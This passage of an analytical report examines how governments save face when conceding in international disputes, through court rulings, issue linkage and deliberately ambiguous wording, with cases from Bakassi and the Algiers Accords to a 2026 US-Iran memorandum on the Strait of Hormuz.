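Libya left within four months. The two governments agreed on the details on 4 April, and the first Libyans departed on 15 April. The UN Security Council (1994) approved a small observer group for a single period of up to forty days. UN Peacekeeping's *Establishment of UNASOG* describes how a Libyan and a Chadian official jointly certified each withdrawal while the observers watched. On 30 May the two governments declared that they were both satisfied with the withdrawal. Libya made its retreat public by asking the United Nations to circulate the declaration, whereas Kennedy had hidden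 his reason for removing his missiles from Turkey.

The ruling probably gave Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, more useful cover abroad than at home, where no parliament or opposition party could remove him. It let him give up the land without appearing to submit to a much weaker neighbour that had recently beaten his army.

Qaddafi had other reasons to comply. Libya was under United Nations sanctions over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, and defying the ICJ would have undermined the cases Libya had brought there about that dispute. He may well have wanted to leave the strip before 1994, which would be consistent with the selection objection, but he had not managed to do so through direct talks.

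### Nigeria hands over Bakassi

The Bakassi peninsula, on the border between Nigeria and Cameroon, lies in waters rich in fish and oil and affects access to a Nigerian naval base. Most of its inhabitants considered themselves Nigerian. *Pacific Settlement of Border Disputes* (Issaka and Ngandu, 2008) describes an earlier attempt to settle the border by negotiation, in which Nigeria's leader, General Yakubu Gowon, signed an agreement with Cameroon's president in June 1975. General Murtala Mohammed replaced Gowon that summer, and within weeks his government declared the agreement illegal and began to claim Bakassi.

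Cameroon sued Nigeria at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in 1994, after Nigerian troops had moved into the Bakassi peninsula. Nigeria had accepted the court's jurisdiction in general terms but tried and failed to stop this case. The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, therefore sought a more specific commitment. On 5 September 2002 he met Presidents Paul Biya of Cameroon and Olusegun Obasanjo of Nigeria in Paris, and both promised to respect and implement the decision. Five weeks later, the court awarded Bakassi to Cameroon on the basis of a 1913 agreement between Britain and Germany.

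The court ruled for Nigeria on some points, rejecting the sea boundary that Cameroon wanted further offshore and Cameroon's claim for compensation. Even so, PA-X, a database of peace agreements, describes Nigeria as slow to accept the ruling. Nigeria's foreign minister, Joy Ogwu, later said that her government had accepted the verdict while calling for an agreement that would bring "peace with honor for both sides". In November 2002 the two presidents asked Annan to set up a joint commission, which dealt with other parts of the border first. Nigeria gave up 33 villages near Lake Chad in 2003, and Cameroon gave two of them back.

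The agreement on Bakassi took until June 2006, when the presidents met at Greentree, an estate near New York. Cameroon and Nigeria's *Agreement Between the Republic of Cameroon and the Federal Republic of Nigeria* spread the transfer over seven years:

- Nigeria would withdraw its troops within 60 days, or 90 in exceptional circumstances.
- It could keep civil officials and police in one zone for two more years. The zone covered about 18% of the territory.
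- Cameroon would then govern the zone under special rules for five years. Nigerian residents returning directly from Nigeria would not face its customs or immigration laws, and Nigerian police could enter to investigate incidents that involved only Nigerians.
- Cameroon could not force Nigerian residents to leave or to change nationality.

In the agreement's first article, Nigeria recognised Cameroon's sovereignty, and a later article stated that the agreement did not modify the judgment. Nigeria still gained time, as well as protection for its people. Issaka and Ngandu report that the phased transfer, based on a nineteenth-century arrangement between Ecuador and Peru, was seen as a "face-saver" for Nigeria.

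The arrangement nearly failed in November 2007, when raiders killed 21 Cameroonian soldiers and the Nigerian Senate tried to block the transfer. Umaru Yar'Adua, who had succeeded Obasanjo that May, went before the Senate in December and confirmed his commitment to the ruling. Nigeria handed over the zone in August 2008, and Cameroon took full sovereignty in 2013.

In 1975 a new Nigerian leader disowned the earlier agreement within weeks, whereas Yar'Adua defended a settlement he had not signed. This contrast is some of the best evidence that a ruling can give a government cover that a negotiated concession cannot. But circumstances had also changed, since Nigeria now had an elected government and Britain and France were pressing for completion. Ibrahim Gambari, a senior United Nations official, thought the judgment alone would not have calmed the dispute.

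The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Stateless in Bakassi* estimates that the settlement left tens of thousands of inhabitants, possibly more, without access to nationality or citizenship rights. The agreement protected Nigerian nationals from having to change nationality, but it did not explain how people would prove which nationality they had.

### China rejects the South China Sea award

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires its members to accept binding procedures for some maritime disputes. China joined in 1996 and in 2006 excluded several kinds of dispute, as the convention allows, including those over sea boundaries and historic title. When the Philippines began arbitration in 2013, China refused to take part, arguing that the case was really about sovereignty and boundaries and that the arbitrators had no power to decide either. In July 2016 the tribunal ruled that China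 had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea, and China called the award null and void.

Chinese leaders had told their public for three years that the tribunal had no authority, so they could hardly use it as an excuse to yield. Their public promise to ignore the award also made obeying it more damaging. They risked little by defying it, because China could veto any enforcement by the Security Council. The United States had been in a similar position in 1986, when it rejected an ICJ ruling in favour of Nicaragua.

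China did give a little ground on fishing. The tribunal had found that China acted unlawfully in keeping Filipino fishermen away from Scarborough Shoal. Soon after the new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, set the award aside and visited Beijing in October 2016, the fishermen were able to return to waters around the shoal. China could present this as goodwill towards a friendly president, which was easier than obeying the tribunal. A goodwill gesture was also easier to reverse, and Chinese ships later obstructed the fishermen again.

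### Testing the conditions on newer cases

These cases suggest that a government is more likely to comply when it agreed in advance to obey, had a real chance of winning, gets something from the ruling, and has time to carry it out. Prior consent seems the most important, because Libya and Nigeria had promised to obey and China had promised not to. But governments that are already willing to comply are more likely to make that promise, so consent may partly reflect their willingness rather than cause them to comply. Libya's withdrawal shows that the loser can comply without getting anything. Time mattered more in Bakassi than in the sparsely populated Aouzou Strip, where the transfer would disrupt far fewer lives.

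A recent case between Gabon and Equatorial Guinea fits this pattern so far. The two countries had agreed to let the ICJ decide which legal titles governed three small islands in waters that may hold oil and gas. On 19 May 2025 the court ruled for Equatorial Guinea. It preferred a 1900 treaty between France and Spain to a 1974 accord that Gabon relied on, according to *Gabon, Equatorial Guinea Settle Decades-old Border Dispute* (2026). The judgment needed a further agreement, as in Bakassi, and the governments signed it at the African Union on 28 July 2026.

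The Government of Equatorial Guinea's *Guinea Ecuatorial y Gabón firman el acuerdo hacia la resolución pacífica* (2026) reports that its foreign minister insisted at the ceremony that signing the agreement with Gabon did not reopen the case. Gabon sent the president of its Constitutional Court, who also led its national commission on the dispute. L'Union's *Gabon-Guinée équatoriale* quotes him calling the agreement "a new era of cooperation". Having a judge sign helped Gabon present a territorial loss as a legal matter, but it did not end the argument at home. allAfrica's *Mbanié* (2026) reports heated debate in Gabon, where one deputy wanted to return to the spirit of the 1974 talks.

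Venezuela's dispute with Guyana over the Essequibo region will be a harder test. An arbitral tribunal drew the border in 1899. Venezuela respected the award for more than six decades before declaring it void in 1962, according to *127th Anniversary of the Arbitral Award of 3 October 1899* (2026) by Guyana's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, so even long compliance does not guarantee that a ruling will last. The ICJ finished hearing arguments about the award's validity in May 2026, and a decision was expected early in 2027, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Guyana reaffirms confidence in International Court of Justice* (2026).

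Venezuela's acting president, Delcy Rodríguez, has already rejected whatever the court decides. *Venezuela reaffirms historic defense of Guayana Esequiba and disowns interference* (De La Cruz, 2026) quotes her as saying that "the sun of Venezuela rises in the Esequibo, and that is final". Unlike Obasanjo's promise in Paris, which made it easier for Nigeria to accept a loss, Rodríguez's statement will make it harder for Venezuela, much as China's early refusals did for China.

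Guyana has promised to obey the ruling, but its government expects to win, so the promise was easy to make. Jamaica Observer's *Guyana rules out talks with Venezuela over Essequibo* (2026) reports that Guyana has also refused Venezuela's demand for direct talks. If Guyana wins, it may have to reconsider that refusal, because Venezuela could find it easier to make concessions in talks that never mention the court than to obey a judgment it has taught its public to reject.

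## How does adding issues let each side claim a gain?

A court usually decides one question, such as who owns an island, and the government that loses has to explain the loss. Negotiators can add a second question and let that government win it. Issue linkage means joining separate disputes in one bargain, so that a gain on one offsets a loss on another. The bargain is a package deal if the sides must accept or reject it as a whole. A side payment is money, or another benefit from outside the dispute, that one side gives the other in return for a concession.

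### More to share, and something to announce

Suppose A values winning issue one at 8 and issue two at 3, while B values them at 3 and 8. If they split each issue evenly, each side gets 5.5. If A takes all of issue one and B takes all of issue two, each gets 8. The trade raises their combined total by 5 because each issue goes to the side that cares more about it. It also lets each government announce a complete victory on one issue, whereas after an even split both would have to explain partial losses on two.

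The extra value from a trade can break a reputational deadlock even if reputations suffer as much as before. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning both issues by fighting, would lose 6 in the fight, and would lose 8 in reputation by settling. Fighting is worth 5.5 − 6 = −0.5 to each side. They would rather fight than accept an even split, which is worth 5.5 − 8 = −2.5, but they would accept the trade, which is worth 8 − 8 = 0.

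Trading one issue for another could also help even if both sides valued the two equally and the trade created no extra value. Each side would have a gain to announce, which could lower its reputational losses enough to allow a deal, as a mediator's proposal can.

In the earlier condition for a deal, combined reputational costs could not exceed the combined costs of fighting. If a trade creates extra value g, the condition becomes

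r_A + r_B ≤ c_A + c_B + g.

In the two-issue example, that is 16 ≤ 12 + 5. A human or AI mediator can look for such trades by privately asking each side which issues matter most to it.

A visible gain in return for a concession protects a party's reputation because a resolute party would accept a good trade too. In the earlier Bayesian example, a plain concession lowered observers' belief in a party's resolve from 0.60 to 0.16. If resolute parties would accept the trade with probability 0.7 and irresolute ones with probability 0.8, belief falls only to 0.42 / 0.74, or about 0.57. But observers have to see both halves of the trade. In the secret missile exchange over Cuba and Turkey, most of the world saw Khrushchev withdraw his missiles from Cuba without knowing that the United States had agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey.

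### The Algiers Accords

On 4 November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Hostage Crisis*, they vowed to hold its staff until the United States sent back the deposed Shah to stand trial. Ten days later President Carter froze Iran's assets under American control. The Shah died in July 1980, and that November the Majlis, Iran's parliament, set four conditions for releasing the hostages. The United States had to release the assets, settle the legal claims against Iran, return the Shah's wealth and promise not to interfere in Iran.

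Algeria carried proposals between the two governments. The final text, the Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), is a statement by Algeria rather than a treaty between the enemies. It lists "interdependent commitments" that each of them had formally accepted, and it follows the four points of the Majlis:

- The United States pledged that it "is and from now on will be" American policy not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs. Iran had asked for the words "from now on", which hinted at past interference, while "is" spared Washington from admitting any.
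- The United States would restore Iran's finances, as far as possible, to their position before the freeze.
- Lawsuits between each government and the other's citizens would end, and binding arbitration would replace them. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal has nine members, three of them chosen by each government and three from other countries.
- The United States would freeze the property of the Shah's family in America while Iran sued for it there.

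Neither government trusted the other to go first. A commentator on Tehran radio said on 6 January that Iran would not accept the signature of either Carter or President-elect Reagan as a guarantee. The solution was to put the money in a Bank of England account under the instructions of Algeria's central bank. On 20 January an Algerian airliner brought the 52 hostages to Algiers after 444 days in captivity (Chikhaoui, *40 Years Later*, 2021). Once Algeria's central bank confirmed that they had left Iran safely, the Bank of England began to pay out. According to a 1986 award by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, $3.667 billion went to the Federal Reserve Bank to pay off bank loans to Iran and its state bodies.

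Iran had started explaining the deal to its public before it was complete. The Congressional Research Service's *The Iran Hostage Crisis* (1981), a daily chronology, describes Tehran radio commentaries from 2 January that accused the Americans of distorting Iran's "legitimate demands" for its own money by calling them "ransom", and said that Washington had "implicitly accepted the terms" of the Majlis. The White House told Americans that the two sides had to finish negotiating by 16 January to complete the exchange before Carter left office, and that it did not know what Reagan would do after that. Iranian and Soviet media called this an ultimatum.

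The financial terms helped Washington answer the charge that it had paid a ransom, since it was returning Iranian money and several billion dollars of that went to Iran's creditors. Because claims would go to a tribunal, Iran could say that it had escaped lawsuits in American courts, and the United States could say that its companies would still get a hearing.

The deal created less new value than the trade in the two-issue example, because each side mostly gave back what it had taken in November 1979. But it let each side describe what it received as rightfully its own. Iran was also under pressure to settle. It was at war with Iraq, its merchants were complaining about a stagnant economy, and Reagan, who had called the Iranians "barbarians", was about to take office.

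### Alliances and farm trade

Researchers who study only signed treaties cannot tell whether linkage helped produce them, because they never see the offers that failed. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, therefore searched diplomatic histories for alliance talks that had collapsed. The data cover 308 negotiations involving European powers between 1815 and 1945, 127 of which ended without agreement. Poast compared talks that included an offer of trade cooperation with otherwise similar talks that did not.

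Between 1860 and 1945, a trade offer raised the chance of an alliance by 36 percentage points. But historians may have left some offers out of their accounts of failed talks. After allowing for this, Poast estimated the effect at 23 points at most. Between 1815 and 1859, when governments valued trade agreements less, such offers seemed to reduce the chance of agreement by 51 points. Only twelve negotiations in the data set included a trade offer, so all these estimates are shaky, especially the early one.

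Linkage may also help agreements last. Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, examined buffer states, which lie between two recently warring rivals. Buffer states in alliances with trade provisions suffered fewer invasions, and their allies broke the terms less often. Because would-be allies are not usually testing each other's resolve, these results are only indirect evidence about reputational deadlock.

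Farm trade is closer to reputational deadlock, since politicians who open their markets can look as if they have given in to foreigners at their farmers' expense. Davis (2001), in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, analysed 153 cases in which the United States asked Japan to lower a farm trade barrier and 114 in which it asked the European Union. Davis rated how tightly each negotiation tied farming to industry or services. The predicted chance of major liberalisation was higher with the tightest links than with none, by 70 percentage points in Japan and 41 in Europe.

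Packaging issues together gives other domestic groups a reason to support a concession. In December 1991 the head of the world trade body proposed that countries settle all sectors together in the Uruguay Round of global trade talks. Japan's export association endorsed the proposal at once and urged the government to be more flexible on farming. Japan later ended its ban on rice imports. But in the Tokyo Round of the 1970s, negotiators had treated agriculture as a side issue, and Japan kept its quotas on products from rice to canned pineapples, according to Schoppa's *Agricultural Trade*.

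Davis also found that American threats worked much better when Japan's ruling party had a secure majority. With a specific threat, the predicted chance of major liberalisation was 15% if the party held 40% of the seats in the lower house and 74% if it held 60%. The effect of a package did not depend on the party's strength. This difference fits the idea of political cover, as it suggests that a weak government could accept a package more safely than it could give in to a threat.

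The size of the effect is less certain than it appears, because many of the tightly linked cases came from the Uruguay Round and Davis counted each commodity as a separate case. Anything else unusual about that round could therefore account for part of the result.

There is less statistical evidence on military crises. Morgan's *Issue Linkages in International Crisis Bargaining* (1990) used a spatial model, which treats each issue as a dimension and each side's preferred settlement as a point. A second issue gives the sides more directions to move towards each other. Morgan argued that existing explanations of why linkage fails were inadequate, and that success depends on the characteristics of the issues and the disputants. This helps explain why adding an issue can settle some crises and not others, but it does not show how often linkage works.

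### Giving up one issue to be believed on another

A government that says it will fight for its only demand tells its opponent little, since a bluffer would say the same. In *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, Trager (2010) showed that private statements become more believable when there are two issues, because a government can admit that one of them is not worth a war. At Vienna in 1961, Kennedy told Khrushchev "We are not now talking about Laos" to make him understand that Berlin was different.

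In Trager's example, a government gets a payoff of 50 from peace if it wins both issues, and 20 from war. Losing an issue lowers its payoff from peace by 35 if the issue is important to it and by 5 if not, so it will fight only over important issues. Its opponent thinks each issue has a 60% chance of being important to the government.

Suppose only issue one is important. If the government says so, the opponent believes it and concedes that issue, which leaves the government with 45. If it claims that both are important, the opponent concedes both 64% of the time and otherwise concedes neither, which leads to war. The claim is therefore worth

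0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 20 = 39.2.

Exaggerating puts the important issue at risk for the sake of a minor one, so the government does better by telling the truth.

This honesty also makes a demand for both issues more believable. Because governments that care about one issue say so, a claim to care about both can come only from those that would fight for both (36% of all governments) or for neither (16%). The opponent's estimate of the chance that the government will fight unless it gets both therefore rises from 36% to 69% (0.36 / 0.52). Such statements are less informative when the opponent seems likely to give way, because governments then gain more from bluffing.

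Conceding one issue may therefore strengthen a party's reputation for resolve on another. The political scientist James Morrow had argued that offering to link issues can look weak. Trager replied that this belief can perpetuate itself, because if negotiators take every compromise for weakness, nobody offers one and nobody finds out that the belief was wrong. But he accepted that a concession on one issue can suggest weakness on another, especially when the two are very similar. Schelling's example of California and Texas is an obvious case, whereas conceding a trade quota is less likely to suggest weakness over a border.

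### Ransom, contagion and things not for sale

A side payment can compensate a party for the reputation it loses by yielding. Sechser (2010) uses this idea to explain why threats against much weaker states often fail. The weak state worries that appeasing an aggressor will damage its reputation. The strong state could offset that damage with a side payment or a smaller demand if it recognised the weak state's concern.

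Paying can damage the payer's reputation. Suppose a government pays 10 to free some captives, and another kidnapping would cost it 40. If paying raises the chance of another kidnapping by 30 percentage points, the expected cost of paying is 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 22. The Algiers Accords limited this problem by promising to restore Iran's finances to their position before the freeze, so the main payment gave Iran little beyond what it had before the crisis. Iran did also gain a pledge of non-intervention and help in pursuing the Shah's wealth.

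Even a friendly government may raise its price once money is part of the negotiation. When the Obama administration asked Yemen's president to start a rehabilitation programme for Yemenis held at Guantánamo Bay, he replied, "How many dollars will the US bring?" The two governments then had to argue about the price as well as the prisoners.

When issues are tied together, a deadlock on one can also hold up the rest. In December 1990 a dispute over farming stalled the whole Uruguay Round, including the talks on industry and services. Yet Davis notes that this failure helped to persuade European ministers that they had to reform their farm policy, so linking the issues also created pressure to end the delay. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001), which models agreements on trade and cross-border pollution, similarly finds that the effect of requiring countries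 to settle several issues together varies from case to case.

Some issues are hard to trade because people think it is wrong to exchange them for anything else. In the two-issue example, A gives up issue two because winning issue one is worth more to it. If A's public thinks that no decent government would trade away issue two, offering more on issue one may only insult them, and a leader who accepted could look corrupt as well as weak.

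In the Korean War talks, a dispute over prisoners did much to block a settlement for two years, even though the two sides had other matters to trade, such as the line between North and South. The communist governments feared that many of their captured soldiers would choose not to come home. President Truman said he would not buy an armistice by sending people back to slaughter or slavery. Under the 1953 armistice, a commission of neutral states took custody of the prisoners who refused to go home, so neither side had to trade them for territory.

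## When does deliberately vague wording keep the peace, and when does it fail?

Negotiators who cannot agree on an issue, trade it away or hand it to a court may still sign a sentence left deliberately unclear so that each side can read it its own way. This is called constructive ambiguity, a term usually credited to Henry Kissinger, who used it while mediating between Egypt and Israel in 1973.

An ambiguous clause is public, unlike a secret concession, but each leader can tell voters that it gives them what they wanted. The opponent also learns less about a government's resolve than it would from a plain concession, because even a resolute government might sign wording that it could later interpret in its own favour.

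Negotiators have several ways to leave a point unclear:

- **A phrase with two readings.** In November 1973 Israeli forces had surrounded Egypt's Third Army. The two sides agreed to start talks "to settle the question of the return to the October 22 positions" as part of separating their forces. Egypt took this to mean that Israel must go back to those positions, and Israel took it to mean only that they would talk.
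- **Versions that differ between languages.** Each side relies on the version it prefers.
- **Silence.** In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait believed in one China that included Taiwan. It did not say whether it agreed.
- **Contradictory principles side by side.** The parties endorse both and leave open which one prevails.
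- **A postponed decision.** In the Oslo agreement of 1993, Israel and the Palestinians left Jerusalem, refugees and borders to later talks.

A phrase with two readings hides the disagreement from voters, who would see that a postponed decision was still open. The ambiguous phrase therefore protects leaders better at first than postponement does, but it can cause more anger later.

### The missing "the"

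The UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242 in November 1967, five months after Israel captured the Sinai, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank and the Golan Heights. The resolution called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict" and for all states in the region to live in peace. Because the English text has no "the" before "territories", Israel could argue that it had to leave only some of them. The French text, also official, has "des territoires", which suggests all of them, and Arab governments relied on it.

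Lord Caradon, the British ambassador who sponsored the resolution, deliberately left out the definite article because he thought the prewar borders had been unsatisfactory. The resolution also combined principles that supported different outcomes. Its preamble ruled out acquiring territory by war, while a later passage affirmed every state's right to "secure and recognized boundaries", which Israel took as grounds for changing the old borders.

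Egypt, Jordan and Israel all accepted Resolution 242, but nobody had the authority to decide what it meant. The UN envoy, Gunnar Jarring, could only carry proposals between them. The resolution did not stop Egypt and Syria from going to war in October 1973 to recover their land, but it gave later negotiators a text that Egypt and Israel had already accepted. The two countries used it as a basis for their 1979 peace treaty, which replaced the vague wording with a precise border and committed Israel to returning the whole Sinai. Nobody has settled what the resolution requires in the West Bank.

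### Two meanings of "sorry"

An ambiguous American letter worked much faster in 2001. On 1 April, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, was lost, and the damaged American plane landed without permission on Hainan Island, where China held its 24 crew members. China demanded an apology, but the United States refused because it thought its crew had done nothing wrong.

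In a letter he gave China's foreign minister on 11 April, the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, wrote that Americans were "very sorry" for the loss the Chinese people and Wang's family had suffered, and "very sorry" that the plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. He did not accept blame for the collision or promise to stop the flights.

In English, "sorry" can express either sympathy or guilt. Chinese state media used the phrase *shenbiao qianyi*, which conveys a deep apology, while American officials insisted they had expressed regret and not apologised. The crew left China the next day.

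The letter worked because China could release the crew without anyone settling what "sorry" meant. The two governments took up the disputes that required action in separate talks. American surveillance flights resumed in May, and China returned the plane in pieces in July. China asked for about $1 million for its costs and refused an American offer of $34,567, but neither government thought the difference worth another crisis. The disagreement over surveillance flights near China's coast continued and led to more dangerous encounters in later years.

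### Guns and government in Northern Ireland

The vague clause in the Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 concerned something people had to act on. The agreement set up a power-sharing government in Northern Ireland between unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who wanted a united Ireland. Many unionists would not sit in government with Sinn Féin while the IRA kept its weapons.

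In the Good Friday Agreement, the parties promised to use "any influence they may have" to get all paramilitary groups to disarm within two years of the referendums on it. They did not say whether the IRA had to start before Sinn Féin took office. Sinn Féin could also argue that it had promised only to use its influence, since the IRA itself had signed nothing.

David Trimble, who led the largest unionist party, had trouble persuading his colleagues to accept this. On the final afternoon the British prime minister, Tony Blair, gave him a letter saying that disarmament should begin straight away. The letter did not bind Sinn Féin, but it gave Trimble something to show his party. When voters approved the agreement in May, many unionists thought they were voting for early disarmament, while republicans could see that the text set no starting date.

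The disagreement delayed the new government until December 1999, and Britain suspended it ten weeks later because the IRA had not begun to disarm. It returned in May 2000 after the IRA agreed to let two foreign inspectors visit some of its arms dumps. Trimble resigned as first minister in July 2001, and the IRA destroyed its first weapons that October. A year later Britain suspended the government again, for more than four years, over allegations of IRA spying.

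By then the dispute over arms had become a dispute over who would lose face. Ian Paisley's Democratic Unionist Party, which had opposed the 1998 agreement, overtook Trimble's party in 2003 and demanded photographs of the IRA's weapons being destroyed. Paisley said the IRA should wear "sackcloth and ashes". The IRA refused to allow photographs, and a deal fell through in December 2004.

In September 2005 an independent commission led by a Canadian general, John de Chastelain, reported that the IRA had put all its weapons beyond use. A Catholic priest and a Methodist minister had watched, but nobody published photographs. Paisley and Martin McGuinness, a former IRA commander, took office together in May 2007.

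The clause probably made the 1998 agreement possible, since neither side would have signed the other's version. Killings stayed far below their earlier level throughout the argument, which gave both sides a reason to keep negotiating. But disarmament finished more than five years late, and the moderate parties that had taken the greatest risks for the agreement lost much of their support. Jonathan Powell, Blair's chief of staff, later argued that the ambiguity was necessary at the start but became destructive once people had to carry out the deal.

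Powell accepts leaving gaps in order to get started, provided that negotiators fill them later. The commission helped to fill this one because both sides could accept its word on whether the weapons were gone. But it had no power to decide when disarmament had to begin, and disputes over that timing kept bringing down the government.

### Water in a drought

Ambiguity can also give governments room to adapt to events they cannot predict. The 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan had an annex on sharing water. Fischhendler (2008), in *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution*, found that the negotiators had deliberately made parts of it ambiguous. Some ambiguities let each government present the treaty differently at home, which reduced domestic opposition. Others let the governments change the water shares in a crisis without renegotiating. Fischhendler linked this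 approach to unequal power between the sides, high uncertainty and strong concern about sovereignty.

The annex specified how much water Israel would supply to Jordan, but it had no rule for reducing the amount in a drought. The two governments also agreed to find Jordan another 50 million cubic metres a year, without saying where the water would come from or who would pay for it. They set up a joint committee to work out such details.

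In 1999, during a severe drought, Israel announced that it would sharply cut its water deliveries to Jordan. The plan angered the Jordanian public, and their government insisted on its full share. The two governments eventually compromised, and the treaty survived without amendment. This fits the idea that the gaps in the treaty gave them useful flexibility, but Israel had more of it because it controlled the supply and could announce a cut, while Jordan could only object.

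### The Abidjan Accord

Vague terms seem to have undermined the Abidjan Accord, which Sierra Leone's government and the rebels of the Revolutionary United Front signed in November 1996. *Ambiguous Provisions of Peace Agreements* (Foday-Musa, 2026) examined the accord's failure through 40 interviews with people who knew the process well. It concluded that imprecise provisions had weakened trust, encouraged rival interpretations and helped spoilers (people who try to wreck a peace process).

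For example, the two sides agreed that a neutral international group would monitor the ceasefire, but not on how large it would be. When the United Nations proposed about 700 peacekeepers, the rebel leader, Foday Sankoh, rejected them. Soldiers overthrew the government in May 1997 and invited the rebels to join them.

This evidence against ambiguity is weaker than it first appears. The interviewees knew that the accord had failed, which may have affected what they remembered as its faults. Foday-Musa also found some of them through recommendations from others, so they may have held similar views. A rebel leader who did not want peacekeepers might have broken a precise clause as readily as a vague one.

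The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna studied ceasefires in wars between states after 1945. After accounting for other influences, such as how decisively one side had won, she found that peace lasted longer after stronger agreements, particularly those that included demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, outside guarantees or joint commissions for resolving disputes. Fortna did not isolate the effect of vague clauses, but her result for joint commissions suggests that it helps if the parties have somewhere to take disputes about what they agreed.

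### The memorandum on the Strait of Hormuz

On 17 June 2026 Presidents Trump and Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum between the United States and Iran that was vague on a point ships' captains had to act on immediately. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026), Pakistan helped to broker a ceasefire in April and then mediated the memorandum.

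Iran and the United States both claimed victory before anyone had published the text of their agreement. Xinhua's *Iran, U.S. both claim win over MoU amid deep rifts* (2026) quotes an Iranian deputy foreign minister on his country's "great victories". Trump said there was "no argument" that the strait would be free of tolls, but an Iranian news agency reported the same day that ships would pass free for only 60 days. American officials then read the agreement's 14 points to reporters by phone. Iran had still not officially released them, according to CBS News' *Read the 14 points of the agreement between Iran and the U.S.*

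Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) is a transcript of what one official read out. The table compares the terms in that transcript with what each side said they meant, as reported by Xinhua and in Geo News' *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026).

| Issue | Wording | American reading | Iranian reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strait of Hormuz | Iran will use "its best efforts" to arrange safe passage, "with no charge for 60 days only" | Iran must help ships through and may not restrict them by force or charge tolls | The United States has recognised Iran's right to manage the strait, and Iran may charge for services after 60 days |
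| Lebanon | Military operations end permanently on all fronts, "including in Lebanon" | Israel need not withdraw and may respond to attacks by Hezbollah | Ending the war in Lebanon is an inseparable part of the deal, and Israeli attacks violate it |
| Frozen assets | Iran can use its money, under procedures still to be agreed | The United States and Qatar will control the money, which could buy American crops | Iran alone decides how to spend it |
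| Enriched uranium | Iran will at least dilute it on site, under international supervision | The United States will help remove it at an "appropriate time" | Iran will dilute it at home and will not send it abroad |

The memorandum was ambiguous in several ways. "Best efforts" could mean helping ships or controlling them. Iran and Oman were to define the strait's future administration in line with both international law and the "sovereign rights of coastal states", two principles that can conflict. The memorandum also postponed a decision on whether Iran could go on enriching uranium.

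Not all of the disagreement came from vague wording, however. According to the transcript, Iran would be able to use the frozen money to pay anyone its central bank chose, which is hard to reconcile with American control over how Iran spent it.

The argument over the strait soon turned violent. CNN's *Vague language and bad faith* (2026) quotes Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, saying on 27 June that the strait remained under Iran's "total oversight and management". Around the same time, the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. Iran later fired on vessels it accused of using a route it had not approved. On 7 July the United States began a larger series of strikes and revoked a licence that let Iran sell oil. Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026) reports that Trump declared the ceasefire over that week and announced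 on 13 July that he was restoring the naval blockade of Iran.

Each government accused the other of breaking the memorandum first, and neither formally declared it void. A regional source told CNN that both sides were using the memorandum to assert a right to attack. The ambiguity that had helped them sign now let each describe its own use of force as enforcing the deal.

The memorandum also made such quarrels hard to settle. The two governments agreed that an "executive mechanism" would monitor the deal, but they had not yet created it. Another paragraph made talks on a final agreement conditional on both sides starting and continuing to carry out the terms on the strait, the blockade, oil sales and frozen assets. A dispute over the strait could therefore stop the talks meant to resolve the remaining issues.

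By early August Iran and Oman had nearly finished drafting an arrangement for the strait. Becatoros, Magdy and Superville (2026), in *Iran and the US say a Strait of Hormuz deal is close*, reported that the arrangement would probably depend on the United States lifting the blockade, and said the June agreement had collapsed. The deadline for a final agreement passed on 17 August. In late November the blockade was still in place, and Trump threatened to sink Iranian ships that tried to break it, according to Euronews' *Iran vows 'every means' to counter US blockade after Trump threat* (2026).

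On 5 December an Iranian naval commander said the strait was still closed and only five or six ships a day were passing, compared with more than 3,600 a month before the war. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) also reports that Araghchi called the June memorandum an "available basis" for new talks. Like Resolution 242, the memorandum may still be useful to negotiators even though it did not prevent more fighting.

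Clearer wording might not have saved the deal, because the two sides wanted different regimes for the strait. Mohanad Hage Ali of the Carnegie Middle East Centre, quoted by Geo News, said the vagueness reflected how difficult the issues were and how fragile the agreement was. Hard disputes tend to produce both vague agreements and broken ones, so the failure of a vague agreement doesn't prove that its wording was to blame.

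### When the risk is worth taking

The earlier bargaining example shows why governments might sign a vague agreement even if they know it could collapse. Fighting was worth −1 to each side, and an open, even split of the prize was worth 5 − 8 = −3 because of the damage to their reputations. Suppose vague wording reduces that damage from 8 to 2, so the deal is initially worth 3 to each side. If someone later has to act on the unclear point, each side loses another 8, because its leaders have already told the public that they won it. With a 40% chance of this happening, the deal is worth

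3 − 0.4 × 8 = −0.2,

which is still better than fighting. If the chance is above 50%, fighting is better. More generally, a side should sign if

s + g − r − qL > F,

where s, r and F are again its share, its immediate loss of reputation and the value of fighting, g is what cooperation adds in the meantime, q is the chance that someone must act on the unclear point, and L is the further loss if that happens.

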